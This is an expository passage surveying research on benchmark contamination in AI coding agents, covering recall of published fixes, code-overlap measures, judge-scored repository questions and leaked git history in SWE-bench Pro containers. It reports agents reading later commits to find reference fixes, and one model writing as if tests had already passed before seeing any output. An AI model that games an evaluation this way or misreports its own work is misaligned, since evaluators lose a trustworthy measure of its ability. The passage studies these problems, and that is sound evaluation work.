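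A follow-up study, *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025), avoids part of this difficulty. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name the faulty files, first from the issue alone and then from the issue and a list of every path in the repository. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, BeetleBox (500 issues from five other popular Python projects) and SWE-rebench (two batches from a benchmark that keeps adding new issues). The table shows how often the models named at least one correct file.

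| Issues | Issue alone (3.5 / 3.7) | With list of paths (3.5 / 3.7) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% / 71% | 84% / 82% |
| BeetleBox | 43% / 45% | 69% / 60% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 35% / 39% | 87% / 82% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34% / 30% | 74% / 70% |

When given a list of file paths, the models locate the faulty file as well for the January 2025 issues as for those in SWE-bench Verified. Vaguer reports therefore can't explain why the models did so much worse on the January issues without the list. They lacked the file names, which they mostly already knew for SWE-bench Verified. The gap of more than 30 points is far too large to be due to the batch having only 109 issues. The BeetleBox result is less clear, because the models still do much worse on it than on SWE-bench Verified even with the list.

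Prathifkumar and colleagues stress the more dramatic finding that the models did almost six times better on SWE-bench Verified than on BeetleBox, but this holds only when an answer must include every file in the fix. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found every file for 65% of Verified's issues and 12% of BeetleBox's. Even with the full list of paths, it found every file for only 21% of BeetleBox's issues, so fixes in BeetleBox probably change more files, and the ratio exaggerates what memory contributes.

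The list of paths shows that the models knew the layout, but it can't show how they knew it. They may remember individual fixes, or they may know the project as an experienced user does. Someone who has worked with Django and reads that `URLValidator` accepts a malformed web address will go straight to `django/core/validators.py` without having memorised the fix.

One way to separate the two is to remove the clues from the issue as well. *Inquest* (2026), a paper on a tool for tracing failures to their source, reports such a test on 1,000 issues from other public projects. Given only an issue's key, such as KAFKA-6624, the model reported no recall and never included a correct file in its first five suggestions. With the title added, it included one for 1.6% of issues. These results make it unlikely that the model had memorized a mapping from issues to files for those projects. They are weaker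 evidence against memory in general, because a key alone is a poor cue and a model may decline to guess. On SWE-bench Verified itself, Chen and colleagues found that newer models could recall affected files or symbols from an issue's identifier and a few fragments of its text.

### Why a high file-guessing score doesn't explain the pass rate

Even if every correct path in the first task came from memory, that would not show that memory accounts for 76% of o3's successes on SWE-bench Verified, or for any other particular share, because in the ordinary benchmark the model can search the repository. *SWE-Tester* (2026) reports that on SWT-Bench Verified, a benchmark derived from SWE-bench Verified, the top result from plain keyword matching recovers 44% of the right source files, and the top 30 results recover 88%. An agent that remembered no paths could still find many of the files by searching.

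Finding the right file also doesn't guarantee a correct fix. In *Loc2Repair*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) measured how much knowing the location helps by telling coding agents which files the reference fix changes. They ran three models on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, with the same scaffold each time. The hint raised the combined pass rate from 44.7% to 52.4%, with 230 failures becoming successes and 114 successes becoming failures. Even with the correct files in the prompt, the agents failed in 714 of 1,500 attempts.

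Memory could be worth more than the 7.7 points. Some agents may have already remembered the file, in which case the hint added nothing and the 44.7% already included the benefit. A model that remembers the file may also remember the repair, which helps much more. Al Awad and Ivanov told the agents which file was faulty, but measuring the role of memory requires removing what the agents may already remember.

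Finding many issues where a model both names the file and passes the tests wouldn't show that memory helped with the repairs either. Claude 4 Opus named a correct file for 73% of SWE-bench Verified, and Liang and colleagues cite a pass rate above 70% for it when it has tools. The two groups must share at least 43% of the issues (73 + 70 − 100), even if remembering the file never helped with a repair. The actual overlap is probably larger, but clear bug reports would increase it even without memory, since they help a model both guess the file and write the fix.

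## Answering questions about a repository with and without access to it

A model that names the right file may have learned little else about the project. Questions about how the code works test more of what it has learned, and researchers can ask each one both with and without giving the model access to the repository. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models and ten of the Python projects in SWE-bench, including Django, SymPy and scikit-learn.

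Each model answers every question under three conditions. In the closed-book condition it gets only the question. In the code-only condition it works as an agent that can list folders, read files and search the code, but the repository has no documentation. In the documented condition it has the same tools and the full repository. Zhang and colleagues subtract the closed-book score from the code-only score to measure what reading the code adds, and the code-only score from the documented score to measure what the documentation adds.

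To remove the documentation, a program deletes all comments and docstrings, which are descriptions that programmers write at the top of a function, class or file. If a function contained only a docstring, the program inserts `pass`, a statement that does nothing, to keep the file valid. It also deletes the documentation folders, the README files and the project's version history. It keeps names, type annotations and text strings, so the purpose of a function called `calculate_distance` is still clear from its name.

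### Writing the answer before the question

Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the answers before the questions, because a question written first may have no clear answer in the code. A program selects a passage of documentation, favouring passages that mention specific code and describe its behaviour. Claude takes its topic from the passage, explores the source code and writes an answer that must go at least one step beyond the passage, for example by following a function into another that it calls. The answer must come with at least three facts from particular files. A model then compares the answer with the original passage and rejects it if the two seriously conflict. A model also checks each claim against the stripped code and deletes or rewrites any that only the documentation supports. Claude then writes a short question that fits the answer, and a rubric listing the points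 that a good answer should cover.

This produced 528 questions that a model should be able to answer from code alone. Another 100 questions are supposed to need the documentation. For these, Claude wrote the answers from the documentation without looking at the code, and the researchers skipped the check against the stripped code.

One of the 528 questions is what pytest, a tool for running tests, does when the functions that clean up after a test raise exceptions (Python's error signals), and how it combines those exceptions. The reference answer is that pytest runs every clean-up function even if some fail, starting with the one added last, and wraps multiple exceptions in a `BaseExceptionGroup`.

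GPT-5.4 acts as the judge. It sees the question, the reference answer, the rubric and the model's answer, and it awards 0 to 5 marks each for accuracy (are the claims correct?), completeness (does the answer cover the rubric?) and specificity (does it refer to particular files and functions?). The score for one question is

(accuracy + completeness + specificity) / 15,

and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. An answer with 3, 3 and 4 marks scores 0.67. These are not pass rates, so a benchmark score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a model got half the questions right.

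### What access to the code adds

| Model | 528 code questions: closed-book | Code only | Documented | 100 documentation questions: closed-book | Code only | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 | 0.682 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 | 0.557 | 0.867 | 0.928 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.639 | 0.859 | 0.950 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 | 0.636 | 0.840 | 0.893 |
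| Mean | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

The abstract reports a mean gain of 0.23 from code access but omits that this figure comes from the 100 documentation questions (0.860 − 0.629). On the 528 code questions, the gain is about 0.36. Scores with code are almost the same on both sets, but scores without it are higher on the documentation questions, which makes the gain there smaller. The 0.36 figure is the better estimate of what code contributes because it comes from questions whose answers are in the code.

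Documentation raises scores by 0.071 on the questions that are supposed to need it and by less than 0.01 on the others. Zhang and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that the design works. They concede that the near-zero gain is partly a result of their procedure, since they had removed every claim that the stripped code couldn't support. The 0.071 gain is more informative because the procedure didn't guarantee it.

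With access to the code, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are practically tied on the code questions, at 0.891 and 0.892. Without it, Claude scores 0.560 (95% interval 0.548 to 0.571) and DeepSeek 0.442 (0.430 to 0.455), a difference too large to come from the choice of questions. Claude seems to have considerably more prior knowledge of these projects, which the scores with access don't show. Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek as a strong code reader and a weak memoriser.

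### How much of the closed-book score is memory?

A closed-book score doesn't measure memory alone, because a plausible guess also earns marks. An experienced Python programmer could guess much of the pytest answer, since clean-up code usually runs in reverse order and Python has had a standard way to group exceptions since version 3.11. Some questions also contain part of their answer. One about SymPy asks how data flows from `ipartfrac` through `migcdex`, `igcdex` and `gcdext`, which gives a model several function names and most of the order in which they run.

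Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-QA-Pro*, give an idea of how many marks a model can earn this way. They wrote 260 questions about 26 less popular repositories and discarded candidates that three leading models answered well without seeing the code. On the remaining questions, models that they had not tuned for the task still earned 24 to 29 marks out of 50 without the repository. Their correctness was only 2.3 to 3.4 out of 10, but they got between 8 and 9.3 for relevance and about the same for clarity. A fluent answer on the right topic is thus worth nearly half marks even when most of it is wrong. (The filter also makes the gain from access look bigger than it would on unselected questions, because two of those three models are among the ones with the highest scores on the final test.)

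Zhang and colleagues left out clarity for this reason, but specificity has a similar weakness. Under its instructions, the judge checks whether an answer refers to specific files and functions, not whether they exist. On the documentation questions, every model's highest closed-book score is for specificity, at 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Scoring only accuracy and completeness would lower the mean closed-book score from 0.629 to about 0.57. The score with access to the code would fall by about as much, so the gain from access would stay at 0.23.

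Guessing could also explain a pattern that Zhang and colleagues attribute to memory. Among the code questions, those about why something works as it does have the highest closed-book score, 0.536, compared with 0.479 to 0.500 for the other types. Zhang and colleagues conclude that design reasons are the easiest thing to memorise, but such reasons are also easy to guess, because most design choices in software have something to do with speed, flexibility or avoiding repetition.

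The judge's reliability is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare GPT-5.4's marks with those of humans or a second model. The judge has no access to the repository, so it can only check answers against the reference answer, and it may not credit a correct fact that the reference leaves out. *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), whose question types Zhang and colleagues adopted, reports close agreement between its judge and human raters. However, it used a different judge and five criteria, so this is only mild reassurance. Its results also show that the measured benefit of repository access depends heavily on the criteria. GPT-5.1's overall score rose by 9 points, from 61.4 to 70.8 out of 100, when it could explore the repository, but the gain on correctness and completeness alone was 17 points on the same scale.

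Claude wrote the reference answers and rubrics, which matters most for the comparison with DeepSeek. A model answering from memory has to choose what to mention, and Claude probably chooses points similar to those it put in the rubric. The scores on the documentation questions without the repository fit this suspicion. Gemini is more accurate than Claude (3.28 to 3.05), but Claude covers more of the rubric (3.13 to 2.71). Zhang and colleagues argue that any bias is negligible because DeepSeek matches Claude in the code-only condition, but DeepSeek might have scored higher under a neutral rubric. Yet they attribute part of Claude's closed-book lead to its having written the reference answers.

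DeepSeek may also have lost marks by being more cautious about naming files it could not check, but caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because its closed-book accuracy is also lower than Claude's (2.43 versus 3.05). Claude probably does know more about these projects, but 0.118 is not a reliable measure of how much more. Running the same procedure on projects newer than every model's training cut-off would show how many marks come from guessing, and would take fairly little work because the procedure is automatic.

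### Why subtraction doesn't remove memory

Subtracting a model's closed-book score from its score with access to the repository measures how well it reads code only if what it remembers and what it reads never overlap, and it never uses one to help with the other. This is true even if the closed-book score measures the model's knowledge perfectly.

Suppose a rubric has ten points. A model can recall five of them, and it can find eight by reading the code, including four of the five it recalls. It covers five points closed-book and nine with the repository, so its gain is four. A model with the same reading skill and no memory of the project would have covered eight. Subtracting the closed-book score understates reading skill here because it removes five points for memory, although memory added only one to the final score. Subtraction can also overstate reading skill when the open repository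 cues a memory, because the recalled points are then counted as reading.

Claude started higher than DeepSeek and had less left to gain, so DeepSeek's larger gain (0.450 against 0.331) doesn't prove that it reads code better. DeepSeek gained 81% of the marks still available to it and Claude 75%, a much smaller difference. Gemini gained only 56%, so its weaker result is harder to explain by its starting point.

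Memory may also make the documentation look less useful than it is. Removing Django's documentation from the disk doesn't remove it from a model's weights, and the remaining class and function names can help the model recall it. The models scored 0.860 with code alone on questions that were supposed to need documentation. Zhang and colleagues infer that models can work out much of the documented information from the structure of the code. That is probably true in part, but the models scored 0.629 closed-book on the same questions, so recall could also explain much of the result. In a private project that a model doesn't remember, removing the documentation might lower the score by much more than 0.071. Replacing the names with meaningless ones would help to separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues leave this for future work.

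### Code opened and code used

Gemini scored slightly lower on the code questions with documentation than without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it used some of its limited steps on unhelpful README files. A log of the files the agent opened could test this, since the score reflects only the final answer.

*ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such logs. It contains 1,136 tasks from four existing benchmarks, and in each task an agent has to resolve a reported issue in one of 66 repositories. Experienced developers spent about 40 minutes per task marking the code it requires. They started from the reference fix and traced the functions, classes and data it depends on, leaving out anything unnecessary. To check that the marked code was sufficient, the researchers gave GPT-5 only that code and let it try the task five times. They accepted the marked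 code if at least one attempt passed the tests. When all five failed, other developers marked the task again, and the group agreed on a final version.

During a run, the software records every piece of code the agent opens. Just before the agent submits its fix, it must also list the code it used to write it. Let *R* be the relevant code that the developers marked, *O* everything the agent opened and *L* the code on its final list. Then

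recall = |*L* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|,

precision = |*L* ∩ *R*| / |*L*|,

usage drop = 1 − |*L* ∩ *R*| / |*O* ∩ *R*|,

where the bars stand for the amount of code in a set and ∩ for what two sets share. If a task has 100 relevant lines, and an agent opens 80 of them but lists only 60, along with 90 irrelevant lines, its recall is 60%, its precision 40% and its usage drop 25%. Two further measures describe the search itself. Efficiency is the share of the relevant code that the agent has seen so far, averaged over all its steps, so it rewards finding the right code early. Redundancy is the average share of each newly opened piece that the agent had already seen.

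The table gives results in percent for four models from 2025 on 500 of the tasks, all with the same simple scaffold. Recall and precision are measured on lines of code.

| Model | Pass rate | Recall | Precision | Efficiency | Redundancy | Usage drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0 | 58.8 | 37.4 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 47.2 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 59.1 | 48.7 | 17.9 |
| Devstral 2 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 61.6 | 67.2 | 43.5 |
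| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.4 | 31.3 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 55.8 | 43.1 |

The final lists from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 omitted a little under a fifth of the relevant code the models had opened, while those from Gemini and Devstral omitted more than two-fifths. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often find the right code and then fail to use it, and they think this probably explains the lower pass rates of Gemini and Devstral.

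However, the measure depends on the agent's report of which code it used. An agent may rely on a function but omit it from the list, or list code that had no influence on the fix. Gemini and Devstral also have the highest precision, as expected if they simply write shorter lists. Four models are too few to show that a large usage drop causes failures.

Individual runs give more direct evidence. In one Django task, the code for several database systems ignored a time-zone setting. The agent listed the folders for SQLite and Oracle and reproduced the fault in SQLite, but repaired only the MySQL code. It had also opened the base class for the database-specific versions, yet it looked up the setting in its own way instead of using `connection.timezone_name`, Django's property for this. A different agent, working on the `requests` library, failed at an earlier stage. It read two methods of a class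 but never opened the code that creates objects of that class, and it passed in the wrong kind of data, which caused 26 tests to fail.

Memory complicates this benchmark too, because the tasks come from public benchmarks and GPT-5 may have remembered some of the fixes when it checked whether the marked code was sufficient. Devstral 2 sometimes barely waited for output from the repository. In one Django task, it answered the first prompt with 107 commands at once, wrote as if it had already seen successful tests, and submitted its work in the next message. Li and colleagues suspect that its training data included benchmark tasks or their fixes, but note that it may also have learned a different format for working with tools.

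## Asking models to recite the published fix

An agent's log can suggest that a model has seen a benchmark's answers, as Devstral 2's did in *ContextBench*, but seldom proves it. Researchers can also give the model only a task's identifier and a line of the description and ask it for the developers' fix. If the model writes it out, the fix was probably in its training data. Most of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, whose reference fixes are public and usually short.

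### OpenAI's questioning of three models

In the audit that OpenAI published on 23 February 2026, GPT-5 tried to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reveal any information they had about each task. GPT-5 was given the task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests. It had up to 15 turns per task, and after each one it could rewrite the question, the general instructions or the prefill (the opening words of an answer, which GPT-5 writes and the other model continues).

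After each turn, a judge model looked for new details of the task and graded the evidence from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them by accident, so a second judge checked every strong case for leaks. OpenAI's researchers then read the strong examples they published. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and might have derived a repair instead of remembering it.

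All three models could reproduce the fix, or the exact wording of the issue, for some tasks. OpenAI gives one example per model and no rates, so readers can't tell how many tasks are affected. Some of the examples are also much stronger evidence than others.

Gemini's response is the strongest evidence of memorization. The prompt named the task, django-11099, and asked for its text and fix without describing the bug. Gemini answered that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. It then wrote a patch with the right file, line numbers and change, replacing `$` with `\Z` at the end of two regular expressions. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having seen the task or the fix.

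GPT-5.2 had more help, since its prompt for django-11451 included both the identifier and the hint "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The model produced the line `if username is None or password is None`, exactly as in the reference fix. Only the username check follows from the hint. However, the model put the line before the code that looks for the username under another name, so its patch would reject a correct password whenever the calling code supplied the username as, say, `email`.

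The Claude example shows familiarity with the repository, which is not what OpenAI takes it to show. The task, astropy-13236, comes from an astronomy library, and the question already described what the fix did. Claude named the file and function and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. The fix deletes those four lines, though OpenAI describes them as the change it introduced. They were already in the public source code, so a model that had read an old copy of the file but never seen the fix could have given the same answer.

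### The `edit_only` case

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, asks for a way to stop model formsets, which are web forms for editing several database records at once, from creating new records. The hidden tests require the new option to be called `edit_only`, but the issue doesn't mention that name, and a developer could also choose names such as `allow_new` or `can_create`.

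GPT-5.2 used the right name, `edit_only`. In its chain of thought (the text a reasoning model writes before its answer), it recalled that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and reasoned that the code in front of it might be older than that. It then wrote, "We will implement now. Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI says GPT-5.2 had information from Django's release notes and correctly identified version 4.1. The quoted reasoning is less definite about the version, but the parameter does exist, and the model can't have got its name from the issue.

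This case is stronger evidence than any of the recitations because GPT-5.2 was doing the task in the ordinary way, without being asked to remember anything, and it needed the remembered name to pass. It could have remembered that name from the release notes for a later version of Django without remembering the fix itself, and it still had to write the code that made the option work.

It is harder to tell how often this happens, because OpenAI quotes the reasoning for only one of the 31 tasks. The same audit covers 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly tests that require a particular implementation (35.5%) or check for behaviour that the description leaves out (18.8%). OpenAI considers such tasks extremely difficult or impossible for any model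 or person.

If that were strictly true, no model without inside knowledge could score much above 84%, because only 418 of the 500 tasks would remain. Yet *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 96.6% for Claude Opus 5, or about 483 tasks. At least 65 of these must be tasks the engineers had marked as flawed. Memory would explain this, but so would an audit that judged some tasks too harshly or a model that is good at guessing what developers would do.

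### Revealing the issue a little at a time

Chen and colleagues measured how widespread recall is, with people instead of a model asking the questions. They split each issue in SWE-bench Verified into pieces, ordered from broad to specific. The model first saw the task's identifier and a few of the pieces, with no access to the repository, the fix or the tests. After each round, experts compared its answer with the hidden material and counted only details that were not already in the prompt. They then either revealed more of the issue or stopped and asked the model for something more concrete.

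Every model showed clear evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled lines of the patch or details of the tests on more than 18%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, that is more than 325 tasks and more than 90 tasks, respectively.

The 18% figure is more reliable than the larger one, which also includes tasks where the model only named an affected file or function or described the logic of the repair. Each round of clues makes these details easier to guess. Even concrete lines can be guessed when a repair is very short, but the name of a new test is much harder to guess.

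### Counting shared code

Overlap measures compare the code a model writes in an ordinary run with the published code, so they don't require questioning the model. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 186 tasks in which an agent builds a whole project from a written specification. Each task comes from a public repository, but the agent starts with an empty folder and no internet access, so it can't copy anything from its surroundings.

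Their measure is 12-gram containment. A program splits the code into tokens, takes every run of 12 consecutive tokens, and calculates

containment = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|,

where *G* is the collection of runs in the generated code and *R* the collection in the original, with repeated runs counted separately.

As an example with runs of three tokens, suppose a model writes `return str(task.id)` where the original has `value = str(task.id)`. The model's line has seven tokens (`return`, `str`, `(`, `task`, `.`, `id` and `)`) and therefore five runs of three. Only the run beginning with `return` is missing from the original, so containment is 4/5, or 80%. Two programmers could easily write these lines independently, so Ding and colleagues use much longer runs.

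With 12-token runs, small edits lower containment sharply. A file of 100 tokens contains 89 runs, and changing one token in the middle changes 12 of them, so containment falls to 77/89, or 87%. A model that copied the file but renamed a variable on every line could score close to zero. Because the denominator is the number of runs in the model's output, a model that reproduces a tenth of a project and writes nothing else scores 100%.

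The table gives results for 7 of the 13 models. Containment comes from one run per task, and pass rates average four runs.

| Model | Pass rate | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
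| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |

The other six models built the same projects from the same specifications and never reproduced more than 32% of the original on any task. Standard algorithms and boilerplate therefore can't easily account for 98%.

Copying doesn't seem to have helped much, though. Ding and colleagues compared each model's pass rate on tasks above 50% containment with its rate on the rest. The difference was −0.6 points for Fable 5, +9.6 for Opus 5 and +5.3 for Opus 4.8. With only 24 to 30 high-overlap tasks per model, the standard error is around 10 points, so these figures are compatible with no benefit or a considerable one. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is more informative, because it passed nearly as many tasks as Fable 5 with hardly any overlap.

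Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *SWE Atlas* on tasks that ask agents to restructure code or write tests. They compared the lines each passing solution added with those in the reference solution, using Jaccard similarity (the number of lines in both divided by the number in either). On test writing, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 averaged between 0.08 and 0.11. On restructuring, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the agents wrote their solutions independently.

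The test-writing results support this, but the restructuring results are less clear. Raghavendra and colleagues take them to mean that solutions share a third to a half of their added lines with the reference. But Jaccard similarity understates the shared portion because its denominator includes the lines of both patches. Two patches of equal length with similarity *J* share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their lines, which is 52% for GPT-5.4 and 68% for Claude. Much of this overlap is probably not due to memorization, because restructuring mostly moves existing code around and 64% of these tasks specify the interface that the new code must have. Averages can also hide a few exact copies, so counts above a threshold, like those of Ding and colleagues, are more useful for finding them.

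### Identical answers in separate sessions

A model that remembers a fix should give the same answer every time, while one that works it out should vary. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) used this idea to test Claude Opus 4.6 on nine problems from SWE-bench Verified. The model tried each problem five times, in sessions that shared no history. Song set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but small differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations still produce some variation.

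Let *d* be the diversity of the five patches (one minus their average similarity to each other), *g* their average similarity to the reference fix, and *s* the standard deviation of that similarity. The score is

0.5*g* + 0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.2(1 − *s*),

and Song treats 0.6 or more as a sign of memory. Two Django problems stood out, and they are the same two that Gemini and GPT-5.2 recited for OpenAI. On each, Claude wrote five identical patches without any preceding analysis, and the scores were 1.000 for django-11451 and 0.956 for django-11099. A third problem, astropy-7606, scored 0.641 because the patches were almost identical, although they didn't resemble the reference fix (*g* = 0.283). Song suggests that Claude had memorised a different solution. The other six scored between 0.368 and 0.529.

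Song describes this as perfect separation between contaminated and genuine answers, with a *p*-value of about 0.012. But Song decided which problems were contaminated partly after seeing the results. Song moved astropy-13236 out of the suspected group when it scored 0.509, and moved astropy-7606 in. With the original labels, the two groups overlap.

A more basic objection is that some bugs have only one natural fix. A programmer who knows that `$` permits a line break at the end of a username will write `\Z` every time to prevent it. The bug reports make agreement even more likely. The one for django-11451 suggests the missing line, and the one for django-11099 suggests a pattern ending in `\Z`. Song's prompts included the text of both. The formula can't distinguish such agreement from memory, because five identical patches score 0.5 regardless of the reference fix, and then need a similarity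 to it of only 0.2 to reach the threshold.

Claude's results fit this explanation well. In separate runs with the repository and tests, it solved these two problems in all ten attempts and the other seven in none of 35, so these two may simply have been easier. Song also points out that the suspicious answers arrived 3.2 times faster, but they were about four times shorter. Short answers also give small hardware differences fewer chances to change the text. A fairer test would include recent bugs with one-line fixes. If Claude's patches were identical for those as well, the agreement on the Django problems would be weak evidence of memorization.

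### Answers left in the test environment

A model can also reproduce a published fix because it found the fix during the test. A repository normally includes its history as a series of commits, or saved versions, which programmers inspect with a tool called Git. Benchmark designers reset the files to the version before the fix, but later commits may still be on the disk, and a command such as `git log -p` can display them.

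Gupta and colleagues found that the public containers for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, include each project's later history. (A container is a packaged copy of the project and the software it needs to run.) They made sanitised containers with the same files but without that history, then ran 17 models on the 731 public tasks in both versions. Four models scored more than 3 points lower in the sanitised containers.

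| Model | Pass rate, original containers | Pass rate, sanitised containers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |

The other 13 models changed by less than 2 points, which could be chance. In their summary, Gupta and colleagues put the effect at up to 6.9 points, but that figure leaves out Qwen3-Coder Next, which lost twice as much. They also searched the logs for successful runs in which the agent had displayed the exact commit containing the fix. They found such runs on 5.33% of tasks for GPT-5.4 and 4.67% for Claude Opus 4.6. These are minimum figures, since an agent can see the same code in other commits. When Qwen3.6 27B was instructed to check the project's history before editing, its pass rate in the original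 containers rose from 51.40% to 66.81%, compared with 49.68% in the sanitised ones.

None of these differences measures memory, because the model's weights are the same in both containers. But they show that a patch resembling the published one is poor evidence of memory unless the researchers have blocked such sources. Ding and colleagues gave agents an empty folder and no internet access, and Song deleted the later history. Raghavendra and colleagues also removed the history but left internet access on. Agents searched for content from GitHub in 4 of 210 runs, and all four failed.

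### What a recitation proves

A good recitation, like Gemini's, shows that the information is in the weights, but not that the model uses it when fixing a bug in a repository. Opus 4.5 could quote the Astropy lines that the fix deletes, and its successor Opus 4.6 may well have been able to. Yet Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches for that task, and none passed. The `edit_only` case does show a model using what it remembered, because the passing answer contained a name that the task didn't supply.

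OpenAI reports evidence that models succeed more often on problems they have seen in training, but gives no figures. Even with figures, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because short fixes are usually easier both to recite and to work out.

A model's failure to recite a fix is even weaker evidence about whether it has memorized it. OpenAI gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns and several kinds of prompt to draw out the fix, because a model that ignores one request may respond to another. This approach probably still missed some fixes that a model would have recalled if shown the right file. It also looked for recited text, and a model can locate a bug without being able to quote the code, as o3-mini did in experiments by Liang and colleagues.

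Developers have begun to screen benchmarks for items their models remember, though outsiders can't easily check the results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it said in a footnote that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems, and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without them. Raghavendra and colleagues took this to mean that Anthropic had excluded those problems from its main scores. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes the footnote and objects that the published 64.3% still includes them and that Anthropic doesn't identify them. The quoted wording fits the blog post's reading better. The steady lead shows that the flagged problems don't explain the gap between the two Claude models, but it doesn't show how high either would score without them.

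### The retreat from SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had used its questioning method on Pro as well and found some contamination, but it was rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model had produced a complete fix word for word.

In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed 200 of these as broken, and a separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249. The faults were tests that are too strict, tests so weak that incomplete repairs pass, descriptions that omit requirements, and misleading descriptions. Contamination was not among the reasons for the withdrawal.

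By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, account for some of these passes. To pass the rest, a model would have needed to guess an unstated requirement, remember it or find it in the repository's history. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, which it released later that month, scored 96.0% on Verified and 79.2% on Pro.

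## Checking whether the model had seen the code

A fix may have been in a model's training data even if the model can't reproduce it. If the developers have published that data, researchers can search it instead of prompting the model, then compare how the model behaves on code it has and hasn't seen.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) checked whether models had seen the code for 16,899 bugs from open-source Java projects. Each bug is a mistake in a single statement, such as a wrong operator or function name, that the developers later corrected. Each statement therefore has a buggy version and a fixed version, and a model may have seen both, one or neither in training.

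Few models allow such a study. Of the 50 best on a coding leaderboard in October 2025, only two had public training data, and both were versions of StarCoder2. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested StarCoder2 at 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They also tested Mellum-4B and SmolLM3, two small models that, like StarCoder2, got much of their code from The Stack v2, a 68-terabyte collection of public code.

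### Searching the training data

The researchers searched the collection with Data Portraits. This tool ignores spaces and line breaks, cuts each file into consecutive 50-character pieces and stores a compact fingerprint of each one. Any 99-character stretch of a file contains at least one complete piece, so the researchers padded shorter statements to that length with the surrounding code.

| Found in The Stack v2 | Pairs | Share | Average number of commits before the fix |
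|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |

For 67% of the pairs, the search found neither version in its original surroundings. The models must still have seen many similar lines in other Java projects, so this doesn't mean that such mistakes were new to them.

The grouping is less precise than the exact counts make it seem. A 19-character statement has 40 characters of padding on each side, so the matching piece may cover only 10 of the 19. If the correction lies in the other 9, both the buggy and the fixed versions would match. The index also has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A 99-character query contains 50 overlapping stretches of 50 characters, and if that rate applies to each of them, about 5% of unseen lines would count as seen. Such errors would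 mostly blur the differences between the groups rather than create them.

### The probability of each version

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can measure the probability of a given line without generating any text. Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave the models the code that comes before each bug and recorded the probability of every token in the buggy and fixed versions. They combined each version's probabilities into a single score and treated the version with the higher score as more likely under the model.

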